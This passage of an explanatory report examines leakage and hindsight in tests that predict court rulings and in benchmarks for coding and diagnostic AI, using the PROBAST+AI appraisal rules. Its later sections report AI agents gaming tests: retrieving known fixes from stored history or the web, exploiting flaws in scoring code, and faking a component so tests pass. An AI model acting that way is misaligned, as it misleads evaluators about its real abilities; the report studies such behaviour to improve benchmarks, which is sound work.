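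The programs may have recognised the type of document. When the court rejects an application as unfounded, it issues an admissibility decision instead of a full judgment, and all of these cases counted as non-violations. If such decisions open differently from judgments, a program could use the difference without learning anything about human rights. This would still leak the outcome, because while a case is pending nobody knows which type of document the court will issue.

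How much of the gap counts as leakage depends on the capability claim. Suppose a lawyer wants a prediction on the day the court sends the summary to the government. She has neither the government's reply nor the court's later wording, so the whole gap is leakage. A year later, she has the reply but still no judgment. A program could then fairly use the government's account, and only the part of the gap that comes from hindsight would be leakage.

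Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a program the summary together with the government's written reply. If its score rose almost to the level reached with the facts sections, most of the gap would be due to missing information. If it stayed near 0.65, hindsight would be the more likely explanation. The replies would be hard to get, however, and Aletras and colleagues had the same difficulty with the parties' briefs.

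Medvedeva and colleagues describe an American experiment with a similar ambiguity, in which researchers used complaints about lawyers' misconduct to predict whether the bar association would investigate or close the case. The best program had an F1 of 0.52 using the text of the complaints, 0.55 with details such as the lawyer's history, and 0.70 with codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations. Those codes already reflect a professional's view of the complaint. The program can legitimately use them if it runs after the staff have read the complaint, but not if it is meant to advise someone who is about to send one.

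### Twelve papers out of 171

The Strasbourg experiments are typical of a large field. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions, 78 of them about China and at least 27 about the European Court of Human Rights. They checked whether each paper had used data that would have been available before the judgment. Only 12 (about 7%) had. For another three, they could not tell because the data were private. That leaves 156, which is also the number of law studies that the Princeton list of leakage errors takes from a single review.

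The 12 suitable papers cover nine courts and report scores between 56% and 79%. Many of the others report over 90%, including 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. These figures come from different courts and kinds of case, so the contrast doesn't prove that unsuitable data caused the higher scores. The reviewers also relied on the papers' descriptions of their data rather than checking the datasets.

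Medvedeva's 2021 comparison is stronger evidence because it used the same cases. However, Medvedeva and McBride quote only one result from it, Hierarchical BERT's 2019 score of 0.92 on the facts sections against 0.64 on the summaries. Of the 15 comparisons in the experiment, only LEGAL-BERT's for 2019 had a wider gap. Hierarchical BERT's gap was 0.16 to 0.18 in the three years before, and in 2020 it did slightly better on the summaries. The median gap over all 15 comparisons is 0.16, so the quoted result alone makes the usual loss look nearly twice as large as it was. The direction of the result is still clear, since the facts sections gave the higher score in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

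### Uses of outcome classification

A program that can only classify past judgments may still be useful for studying them. Medvedeva and colleagues argue that it could help researchers identify the facts and arguments that matter most to a court, or find patterns that reveal inconsistency or bias. For example, a researcher might use the program to find cases that read like violations although the court found none, and then examine those cases herself. The program doesn't need to forecast the rulings, because she already knows them.

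The court describes the facts knowing how it ruled, which can mislead her too. If judges describe the facts in a way that fits their ruling, an inconsistent ruling will look consistent, and the program will not flag it.

The same problem affects the main legal conclusion of the 2016 paper. Aletras and colleagues found that the facts of a case were a better guide to the ruling than the legal arguments. They took this as some support for *legal realism*, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But if a court decided every case strictly by legal rules and then wrote a facts section to match, the facts would still be an excellent guide to the rulings. Pasquale and Cashwell add that the experiment left out most of the cases that legal rules alone settled, because the court had rejected those applications early, on mainly procedural grounds.

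The team's explanation for the missing Law sections doesn't account for all of them. The team says a judgment lacks this section when the court has found the case inadmissible, which counts as a non-violation. However, 360 of the 584 cases had no Law section and only 292 were non-violations, so at least 68 cases with a violation must have lacked one too. The team's software may have failed to find the section in some judgments. Aletras and colleagues warn against reading much into the low score for legal arguments, and the unexplained gaps are another reason to be careful.

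Medvedeva and McBride are more critical of classification. They argue that lawyers and their clients learn nothing from its results, because anyone who wants to know how a past case ended can read the judgment. This is true for people who need advice on a pending case, but not for scholars studying how a court writes and reasons.

### Benchmarks built from judgments

Researchers often compare legal AI systems on shared sets of test cases. Medvedeva and McBride name three prominent sets whose inputs come from the facts in judgments. CAIL2018 contains over two million Chinese cases, the ECHR tasks in LexGLUE use cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and ILDC uses cases from Indian courts. A better model tested on these sets gets the same inputs, so it is still classifying past judgments. A modern language model may have an additional advantage, because its training data may include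 the published judgments.

A higher score on such a benchmark may not indicate progress towards forecasting. In the 2021 experiment, Hierarchical BERT scored 0.92 on the facts sections of the 2019 cases, and the SVM scored 0.79. On the summaries of the same cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.65, so choosing Hierarchical BERT for its higher score on the facts sections would not have improved forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride know of no research in which an improvement on one of these benchmarks carried over to real use.

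They accept training a program on judgments, which may help it learn what matters to a court, but they require the test to use only information from before the decision.

Researchers introduced *legal fact prediction* in 2025 to work around the shortage of such information. A program reads the evidence both sides have submitted, predicts which facts the court will accept, and uses those predicted facts to predict the judgment. Systems that learned from the facts in judgments could therefore run before a judgment exists, although any mistake about the facts would carry over into the predicted ruling. In a test of this method, the program is forecasting if researchers take the list of evidence from the parties' filings, but if they copy it from the finished judgment, the court may already have left out whatever it considered irrelevant, and the program again benefits from the court's hindsight.

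## How well can court decisions be forecast before they are made?

Most attempts to forecast court decisions before they are made concern the US Supreme Court, where nine justices review lower-court decisions and can *affirm* them (leave them standing) or *reverse* them. The Court chooses its own cases and tends to pick those it suspects were wrongly decided. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the petitioner, the side that lost below and asked for review, has historically won at least 66% of the time. A program that always answers "reverse" will therefore be right in about two cases out of three.

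### The 2002 experiment

The Supreme Court Forecasting Project compared how well a statistical model and legal experts predicted the Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. The team posted both sets of forecasts online before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyers. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the method and the results.

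The team built the model from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each new case: the region it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of opponent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. Two classification trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, predicted whether the decision would be unanimous. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted the justices' votes one by one. Justice O'Connor's tree, for example, predicted a vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. That prediction was right for one of that term's two University of Michigan affirmative action cases and wrong for the other.

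Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked.

The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 51 of 68 cases, or 75%, while the experts' individual forecasts were right 59.1% of the time. For individual justices' votes, accuracy was about equal, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. The experts were least accurate at predicting the votes of Justice O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote.

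With 68 cases, the model's 95% interval (roughly, the range of true accuracies that fit the result) runs from 64% to 84%. That range includes 66%, the accuracy that always answering "reverse" would achieve in a typical term, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model was better than this rule. The experts probably did worse than the rule. Martin and colleagues warn that the results might have been different in another term. There was no second contest to check this because the panel was too costly and complex to repeat the next year, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*.

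The model's forecasts were also less firmly fixed than the design suggests. Martin and colleagues disclose in a note that a bug in their code had made the original postings wrong, and that they later replaced them. They replaced at least one after the case was decided. In *Press Room Predictions*, Greenhouse (2004) recalls seeing in July 2003 that the model had forecast a 5–4 vote to uphold Texas's ban on gay sex, which the Court had struck down in June. The Supreme Court Forecasting Project's *Lawrence v. Texas* page now lists the forecast as 5–4 to reverse.

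The correction may have been purely mechanical, since the bug affected only the step that derived forecasts from the trees. But a team is more likely to look for a bug after an embarrassingly wrong forecast than after one that was right by luck. If the 75% includes the corrected forecasts, as it appears to, it is partly a reconstruction, unlike the experts' 59.1%.

### Two centuries of past cases

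*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) observes that researchers had designed nearly all earlier models to explain decided cases, not to forecast new ones. In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a later version of the paper's model. They tested it on each term from 1816 to 2015 in turn, training it only on earlier terms. All the outcomes were already known when they ran the test, and nobody had recorded a forecast before the decisions.

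*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that the model got 72% of votes and 70% of cases right. Stiglitz also points out a possible leak, because the model's inputs included the timing of the decision, and a divided Court may take longer to decide. Stiglitz retrained the model and tested it on the 2024 term. It got 75% of cases right with all its inputs and 73% with only those available at oral argument, a difference of about one case. The leak was therefore small, but always predicting "reverse" would also have been right in 73% of cases that term.

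### Crowd forecasts

In 2009 Blackman, a law professor, launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which people forecast Supreme Court decisions before they are made. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, in *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, analyzed more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 players. Stiglitz reports that in the 2024 term the crowd predicted 81% of votes and 76% of cases correctly, while always answering "reverse" would have been right on 65% of votes and 73% of cases. The crowd did far better than that rule on votes but got only about two more cases right.

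FantasySCOTUS accepts predictions until the Court releases its decision, so players can use the oral argument and months of press commentary. Oral argument can change forecasts considerably. When the Court heard a challenge to President Trump's tariffs in November 2025, the government's chance of winning on betting markets fell from about 40% to about 25% in a day, and the government later lost. The 2002 experts had to make their predictions before oral argument, so the crowd's higher score doesn't show that it is better at forecasting than they were.

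In *Justice Alito* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman recalls that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. That figure probably overstates their skill, because the best of thousands of players will usually have been lucky too. There are some signs of skill, though. One player won the league in both the 2022 and 2023 terms, and the 2024 winner told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that they had listened to every oral argument since 2022.

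### The JURI SAYS website

*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a website that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Its inputs, like those in the 2021 experiment, are the summaries that the court sends to governments before it rules. Each month the program trains on earlier data and predicts the most recent month's cases. The team reports 75% accuracy and describes this method as predicting the future.

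However, COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, a review by a research project on law and computing, found that the site showed each prediction only after the judgment was out, although the program could have run earlier. The forecasts are therefore retrospective. The monthly automatic routine leaves little room for tinkering, but outsiders have no forecast dated before the judgment to check.

The right baseline for the 75% is also unclear. COHUBICOL's reviewers think the team tested the program on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, in which case random guessing would score 50%. The monthly scores on the site use the court's actual mix of cases, where always answering "violation" can be right up to two-thirds of the time.

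### A language model trained on the Court's recent cases

Stiglitz trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each justice's vote, using cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, and tested it on cases from the 2024 term. The table compares the model with other forecasters on the 2024 term, including the two older models, which Stiglitz retrained.

| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
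|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Model from the 2002 experiment | 68% | 72% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model, using only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The crowd's forecasts are the only ones in the table that anyone lodged before the decisions.

The 82% is 46 of 56 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 70% to 90%, a range that includes both the crowd's 76% and the rule's 73%. Stiglitz's precision and recall figures allow a more direct comparison with the rule. The model answered "affirm" in only nine cases and was right in seven of them. It gave the same answer as the rule in the other 47, so its whole lead over the rule comes from those nine. Nine coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as seven to two, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

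The model's lead on votes, 74% to 65%, is based on 501 votes, but it is less solid than that number suggests. Predictions of the justices' votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so 501 votes provide much less information than 501 separate cases would.

The model's source material consists of the lower court's ruling, the written arguments from the parties and other interested groups, and the transcript of the oral argument, all of which existed before the decisions. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the Court heard the first case of the term, so its training data can't include the outcomes.

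Hindsight could still have affected the forecasts in one way. Stiglitz gave Llama structured notes on the documents rather than the documents themselves. Other language models, which the paper does not name, wrote these notes, covering such things as the legal stakes of each case. If the decisions were in those models' training data, the notes could have stressed the points that the Court later found important, much as the Strasbourg court may do when it writes up the facts.

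The model's results suggest that any such leak was small. It missed five of the term's six unanimous affirmances, including the widely reported TikTok ruling of January 2025. It did best on the June decisions, which the note-writing models were least likely to have seen, and predicted 90% of them correctly. The June result is only weak evidence, because many June cases divide the justices along familiar ideological lines and are easier to predict anyway. Hindsight in the notes on the training cases could even have lowered the score, by teaching Llama to rely on clues that the test cases lacked. Stiglitz could settle this by regenerating the notes with a model released before October 2024.

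Nobody registered the 2024 forecasts or the analysis. Stiglitz mentions that fixing some badly formatted training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, but doesn't say which cases this was measured on. If it was measured on the test cases, part of the 82% came from tuning. Since September 2025, Stiglitz has also posted live forecasts for the 2025 term on a public research log, which are a better test.

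### General language models on the 2025 term

Some researchers ask a general language model how the Court will rule, without training it specially for the task. Stiglitz cites a 2026 manuscript by Amit Haim and colleagues in which such models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the 2023 term's cases, slightly below the human crowd. That term ended in mid-2024, so the decisions may be in the training data of any model with a later cutoff.

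In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened, so the decisions can't have been in their original training data, though a web search could still have revealed them. They found that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on votes came from knowing which justices usually side together, and the models predicted too many ideological splits. For example, if a model predicts that the six conservatives will outvote the three liberals, but all nine justices side with the conservatives, it gets the winner and six of the nine votes right despite misreading the case.

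In a smaller test, the National Law Review asked three commercial legal AI systems how the Court would rule in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone-location records. It did so after the oral argument and published the answers while the case was still pending. All three systems predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, though the Associated Press had thought the Court seemed inclined to side with the police. Feldman reports that the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, as Chatrie had argued. All three systems picked the right side, but none predicted the margin. This counts as a prospective success, but always predicting a reversal would have picked the same side.

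Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), run with The Economist, used a similar design, inviting people to compete against language models in forecasting several pending cases. But it concentrated on the term's most consequential cases, which may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

### The cases a client brings

Even a perfectly run test on Supreme Court cases would provide little evidence of how well forecasting works on the cases that most lawyers handle. The Court hears arguments in fewer than 60 cases a term, out of thousands of requests. A lawyer whose client has just lost an appeal first needs to know whether the Court will take the case. The 73% success rate applies only to petitioners whose cases the Court has agreed to hear.

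The parties select cases too. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can predict who will win, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial. The disputes that reach judgment are mostly the uncertain ones, and each side wins about half of them. Stiglitz finds some support for this in the model's probabilities, which cluster a little above 50% for reversal and include few cases with almost no chance of reversal. If Priest and Klein are right, a program tested on judgments faces harder cases than a lawyer sees in her office, and its accuracy on the lawyer's cases could be higher or lower.

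The European Court of Human Rights sends only a minority of applications to governments, and JURI SAYS can predict the outcomes of only those. Someone about to apply will most likely be rejected before that stage, and the program cannot predict such rejections.

Researchers can also change the mix of cases they test on. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil cases in US district courts, which are trial courts. Plaintiffs, the people who sue, won about 25% of them. To make scores easier to compare, they tested their programs on equal numbers of wins and losses, and reached 56% to 65% accuracy depending on the type of case. Suppose a program correctly identifies 65% of wins and 65% of losses in 1,000 ordinary cases, of which plaintiffs win 250. It gets 650 right, while always predicting that the plaintiff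 loses gets 750 right. When the program predicts a win, the plaintiff wins about 38% of the time. That is better than the usual 25% and might help a client decide whether to sue, but she would still be more likely to lose than to win.

A case that settles never gets a judgment, so adding more judgments to the test would still leave settled cases out. A law firm could instead record every case on the day the client first comes in and have the program predict the outcome, with settlement and withdrawal among the possible answers. Every case could then eventually be scored, though some would take years.

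## Do the medical rules find leaks in tests of language models and agents?

Most tests of language models use problems that people have already solved. A programming test may use old bugs with known fixes, and a test of diagnosis may use past patients with known diagnoses. Anything people recorded after solving the problem is a post-hoc feature.

Moons and colleagues designed PROBAST+AI for prediction models in healthcare, so applying it to a programming test goes beyond its intended use. The table shows how far its questions still apply. I've included question 3.1, on whether investigators defined and assessed the outcome appropriately, because some of the best-known faults in AI tests are in the scoring.

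| Problem in the test | Closest question | Does the question expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The description of a bug contains the fix | 2.3, 2.4 | Only if somebody added the fix after solving the problem |
| The project's files include later changes | 2.4 | Yes, if the assessor counts the files as inputs |
| The model saw the solution in training | 4.5 | Rarely, because developers seldom disclose the training data |
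| The scoring rejects good work or accepts bad work | 3.1 | Yes, though this is not a leak |
| A doctor who knew the diagnosis wrote up the case | 2.3 | Yes |
| An agent can find the answer during the test | 2.4 | Only if the assessor considers everything within reach |
| An agent can interfere with the scoring | 3.1 | Only on a broad reading |
| A grader knows whose work she is marking | 3.3 | Only by analogy |

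Question 3.4, on the interval between predictors and outcome, seldom matters here because scoring usually follows at once.

### Coding problems that come with their solutions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request, and has a fix that the project's developers have already accepted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the system being tested receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which most AI developers then used.

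Some issues contain the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study in which Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches by an early agent built on GPT-4 and found that the issue spelled out the complete fix in about a third of the cases. (An *agent* is a language model that can run commands and use other tools over many steps.)

Whether that is a leak depends on who wrote the fix and when. If somebody added it after the developers had solved the problem, the text fails questions 2.3 and 2.4. But people who report bugs sometimes propose a fix in the same note. The answer to both questions is then "yes", because the text existed at the prediction moment and nobody yet knew what the developers would accept. As with the doctor's blood culture, the input is legitimate but shows that a person had already done the hard part. A developer may find an agent that turns a suggestion into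 working code useful, but its score is weak evidence of whether it could have found the fix itself.

The case is clearer in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, because people wrote fuller instructions for each task. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked all of them in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found that long lists of requirements often copied the known solution. One instruction told the agent which block of code to change around a decryption step. The corrected version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. Question 2.3 catches this leak because whoever wrote the original instruction evidently knew the answer. The team repaired 18 tasks with such leaks and removed another four. Its engineers also rejected 26 suspected leaks, more than for any other type of fault, so it can be hard to tell a detailed specification from one that gives away the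 solution.

A second leak came from the project files. A code repository stores a record of every change to a project, and the copies that testers gave to agents included changes made after the issue, including the fix. Dan and colleagues report that this happened first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro. An assessor using Question 2.4 will easily catch this leak if she treats the whole repository as an input, but will miss it if she reads only the issue text. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the test, Epoch prevents the leak by deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting off the network.

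Other benchmarks had the same weakness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, reports that all four agent benchmarks its developer used gave models some access to reference solutions, through the stored history or a web search. The developer removed the history, ran its models again and found no significant cheating.

Even a small clue that a problem has since been solved can affect a test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019. The copy of the program installed on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

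### The effect on scores

Jain ran the same models with and without access to the stored history and the open web. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of tasks, show that the leak also changed which model looked better:

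| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (very high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about three points with open access but trailed it by more than four with restricted access. The result is more believable because Cursor published it against its own commercial interest.

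Copying was much more common than these drops suggest. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55 of its 87 points. Its score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed off access, so the model apparently could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them after they blocked the site. An auditor's count of copied answers therefore overstates how much copying inflates the score.

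The drop may also be too large, because the restricted agents mostly could not read documentation online, as a programmer working on a real bug can. Or it may be too small, because a model that can no longer look up a fix may still have memorized it.

In a hospital dataset, nearly every model will use a feature recorded after the outcome. In this benchmark, the leak barely raised Opus 4.6's score but raised its successor's by 14 points, so someone who tested the benchmark with Opus 4.6 could reasonably have concluded that it was sound.

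### OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. Neither of the two reasons it gave was a leak through the inputs.

One was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models. The faulty problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500, but there may be more among the problems it did not audit.

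The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the test material. OpenAI showed this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to the models' scores.

The two faults can reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the option's name and roughly which version of the project had added it. A programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed, so the faulty test gave an advantage to models that remembered it.

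Under PROBAST+AI, faulty tests get a "no" on question 3.1. Memory belongs under question 4.5, but that question begins "If data splitting was done", and a tester who uses a company's finished model hasn't split any data. She might reasonably decide that the question doesn't apply, but if she applies it, she will usually have to answer "no information".

Researchers have tested for memorization indirectly. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that coding agents did worse on SWE-bench Verified when researchers removed familiar features of the repositories, and argues that the tasks had not simply become harder. The surest remedy is to write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 original tasks written by experts and keeps 76 of them private.

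OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and sorts the faults into overly strict tests, missing requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. None of these categories covers leaks, and even a thorough audit of the scoring can miss a leak in the inputs. SWE-Bench Pro had one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the stored history.

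Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 247 of them, the main fault was in the grading programs or the test machine, and in 141 the tests required something the instruction did not state. Only 22 had solution leaks in the instructions, but this count excludes leaks through the stored history and open network, which the team handled for all tasks at once.

Faulty scoring can raise or lower a score. In Aleithan's study, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains one cause. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix, so a patch can break something else without being caught. On the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, the best system passes 99.4% of tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could still contribute, because the fixes are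 older than the models.

### Case write-ups by doctors who know the diagnosis

Tests of medical diagnosis often use written cases, such as exam questions or case reports from journals. Suppose a woman sees her doctor several times over a year about tiredness. Her record contains a sprained ankle, a slightly abnormal thyroid test, a note about stress at work and forty normal results. A specialist eventually diagnoses Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The specialist then writes up the case in eight lines, which include the tiredness, the low blood pressure, a craving for salt and the darkened creases of the palms, but leave out the ankle and the stress.

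Every line of the write-up is true, but it gives a model a much easier problem than the woman's first doctor had. The specialist selected the facts that turned out to matter, as the Strasbourg court does for an applicant. She may also have added findings that the first doctor didn't have, since perhaps nobody looked at the woman's palms or asked about salt until somebody suspected the disease. Even the normal findings are informative, because an author tends to mention those that rule out the main alternatives.

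Question 2.3 catches this, since the person who recorded the predictors knew the outcome. Question 2.4 is less reliable. The palms were dark months before the diagnosis, so an assessor may conclude that this predictor was available, although it was not yet in anyone's notes. To answer correctly, she has to check when each finding entered the notes. Neither question covers the choice of cases, which falls under question 1.3, on whether the participants are representative. Journals prefer unusual or instructive patients, and a model may do better or worse on them than on ordinary patients.

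To measure the effect, researchers can test a model on the same patients twice, once with the specialist's write-up and once with the raw record up to the day before the diagnosis. A lower score on the record could have two causes, as with the Strasbourg summaries. The write-up benefits from hindsight, but it is also short and tidy, and a model may miss details in a hundred pages of notes. To separate the two causes, researchers can add a third test using an eight-line summary of the record, written by a doctor who does not know the diagnosis. If the two doctors are equally skilled, any remaining gap between the model's scores on their summaries would come mostly from hindsight.

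Using patients' own accounts for the comparison removes still more help. The woman in the example would probably say she is always tired and might never mention salt unless asked. A model working from her words has to choose what to ask, whereas the write-up already includes the answers to questions a specialist knew to ask.

The fair version depends on the capability claim. If a doctor will examine the patient and then type a summary for the model, the right input is a short summary written by someone who does not know the diagnosis. If patients will use the model at home, only their own accounts are suitable. The specialist's write-up suits neither claim, but it can still show whether a model knows which disease fits a given set of findings, which is roughly what an exam measures.

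### Answers within an agent's reach

Investigators who test a sepsis model list its predictors beforehand, and an appraiser can go through the list. An agent gathers its own inputs as it works, so its predictors are whatever it opens. Question 2.4 therefore has to cover everything the agent could reach, and someone has to read the run records to see what it used.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs in which agents passed tasks from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent got full credit without properly doing the task. They count it as a violation only if the record shows how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that doing so affected or was meant to affect the grade.

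On SWE-Bench Pro, violations occurred in 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% of those that the later Claude Fable 5 passed, and 11% of those that Fable 5.1 passed. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cannot show that the newest models are more honest, because the team used existing runs with different settings, and agents in some runs may have had less access to the stored history or the network. The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed, so if a model stops copying and fails a task as a result, that task is not counted. Luo and colleagues checked whether this explained the lower rate for Fable 5.1. They found that Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the choice of tasks explains little of the fall.

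An agent may also interfere with how it is scored. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in 30.4% of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring code in the first. Agents can also affect the result without reading the scoring code. Dan and colleagues describe agents that could not download a component they needed and made a fake one outside their patch. The tests passed on the machine where the agent had worked but failed on a clean copy of it. The team now moves each patch to a fresh machine before grading it.

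Medicine has no close counterpart to a model that tampers with the outcome. A sepsis model cannot alter a patient's blood culture, so PROBAST+AI did not need a question about this. Question 3.1 is broad enough to include tampering, but its wording would not prompt an assessor to think of it.

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and found that closing the route an agent had used could leave the same information reachable by another. They therefore ran fresh agents on each repaired task and audited any new passes in the same way.

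Good programmers often look things up, and Jain points out that some tests should allow it. An agent that finds an existing fix for a known bug saves its user time. But new bugs have no existing fix to find, so if the claim is that the agent can repair new bugs, a score that includes found fixes is too high.

### Blinded grading

Question 3.3, on judging the outcome blind to the predictors, has to be adapted for AI tests. In a sepsis study, only the diagnosis requires judgement, because a computer can compare the model's number with it. An essay, a treatment plan or a piece of software has no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge the work itself. The adapted question has two parts. The people who decide what counts as correct should do so before they see the system's answer, and the people who mark the answers should not know which system produced them or whether a person did.

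Automatic tests satisfy both conditions, as death does when it is the outcome in a medical study, but they can miss much of what matters. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested agents on 18 tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but could not be used as it stood, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low quality. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid project maintainers to review patches from AI systems along with the original human fixes. The human fixes show how strict the reviewers were, because some maintainers may reject even a patch that their own project once accepted. This baseline helps only if reviewers cannot tell the AI patches from the human ones. A reviewer who recognises AI-written code may judge it more harshly, and removing the names will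 not hide a distinctive style.

Model graders have their own biases. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favor their own output. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this if the grader is responding to a familiar style, so a grader from another family is the better safeguard. The order in which a grader sees two answers can also affect its judgment, so testers can show each pair in both orders.

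Several of the coding audits used some form of blinding. Jain's auditing model did not see whether a run had passed, so it could not search successful runs more closely for signs of copying. In OpenAI's July audit, five engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 for the automatic review. But they looked only at 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged. If they knew that, they had a reason to expect faults, as a pathologist does after seeing a suspicious scan.

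Dan and colleagues gave each rewritten instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and kept the instruction only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for missing requirements, but it would not expose a leak, because an instruction that gives away the solution makes the tests easier to pass.

Blinding does not guarantee agreement either. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs as earned or unearned and agreed on 34, or 87%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 because most runs fell into one category, where two people would often agree by chance. The same person was harsher in all five disagreements. When they also separated violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs. The model judges gave the same verdict on all 31, but these were probably the easiest runs, since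 two people had already agreed on them.

### Where the medical rules fit badly

PROBAST+AI starts from a model's intended use. Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed procedure for AI evaluations, that developers build general systems such as GPT and Gemini with no specific use in mind. These systems also have no equivalent of a patient population. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask a language model to do, whereas an epidemiologist can say what one would be for adults in an emergency department. SWE-bench, for example, takes its problems from twelve Python projects because their records were public and suitable.

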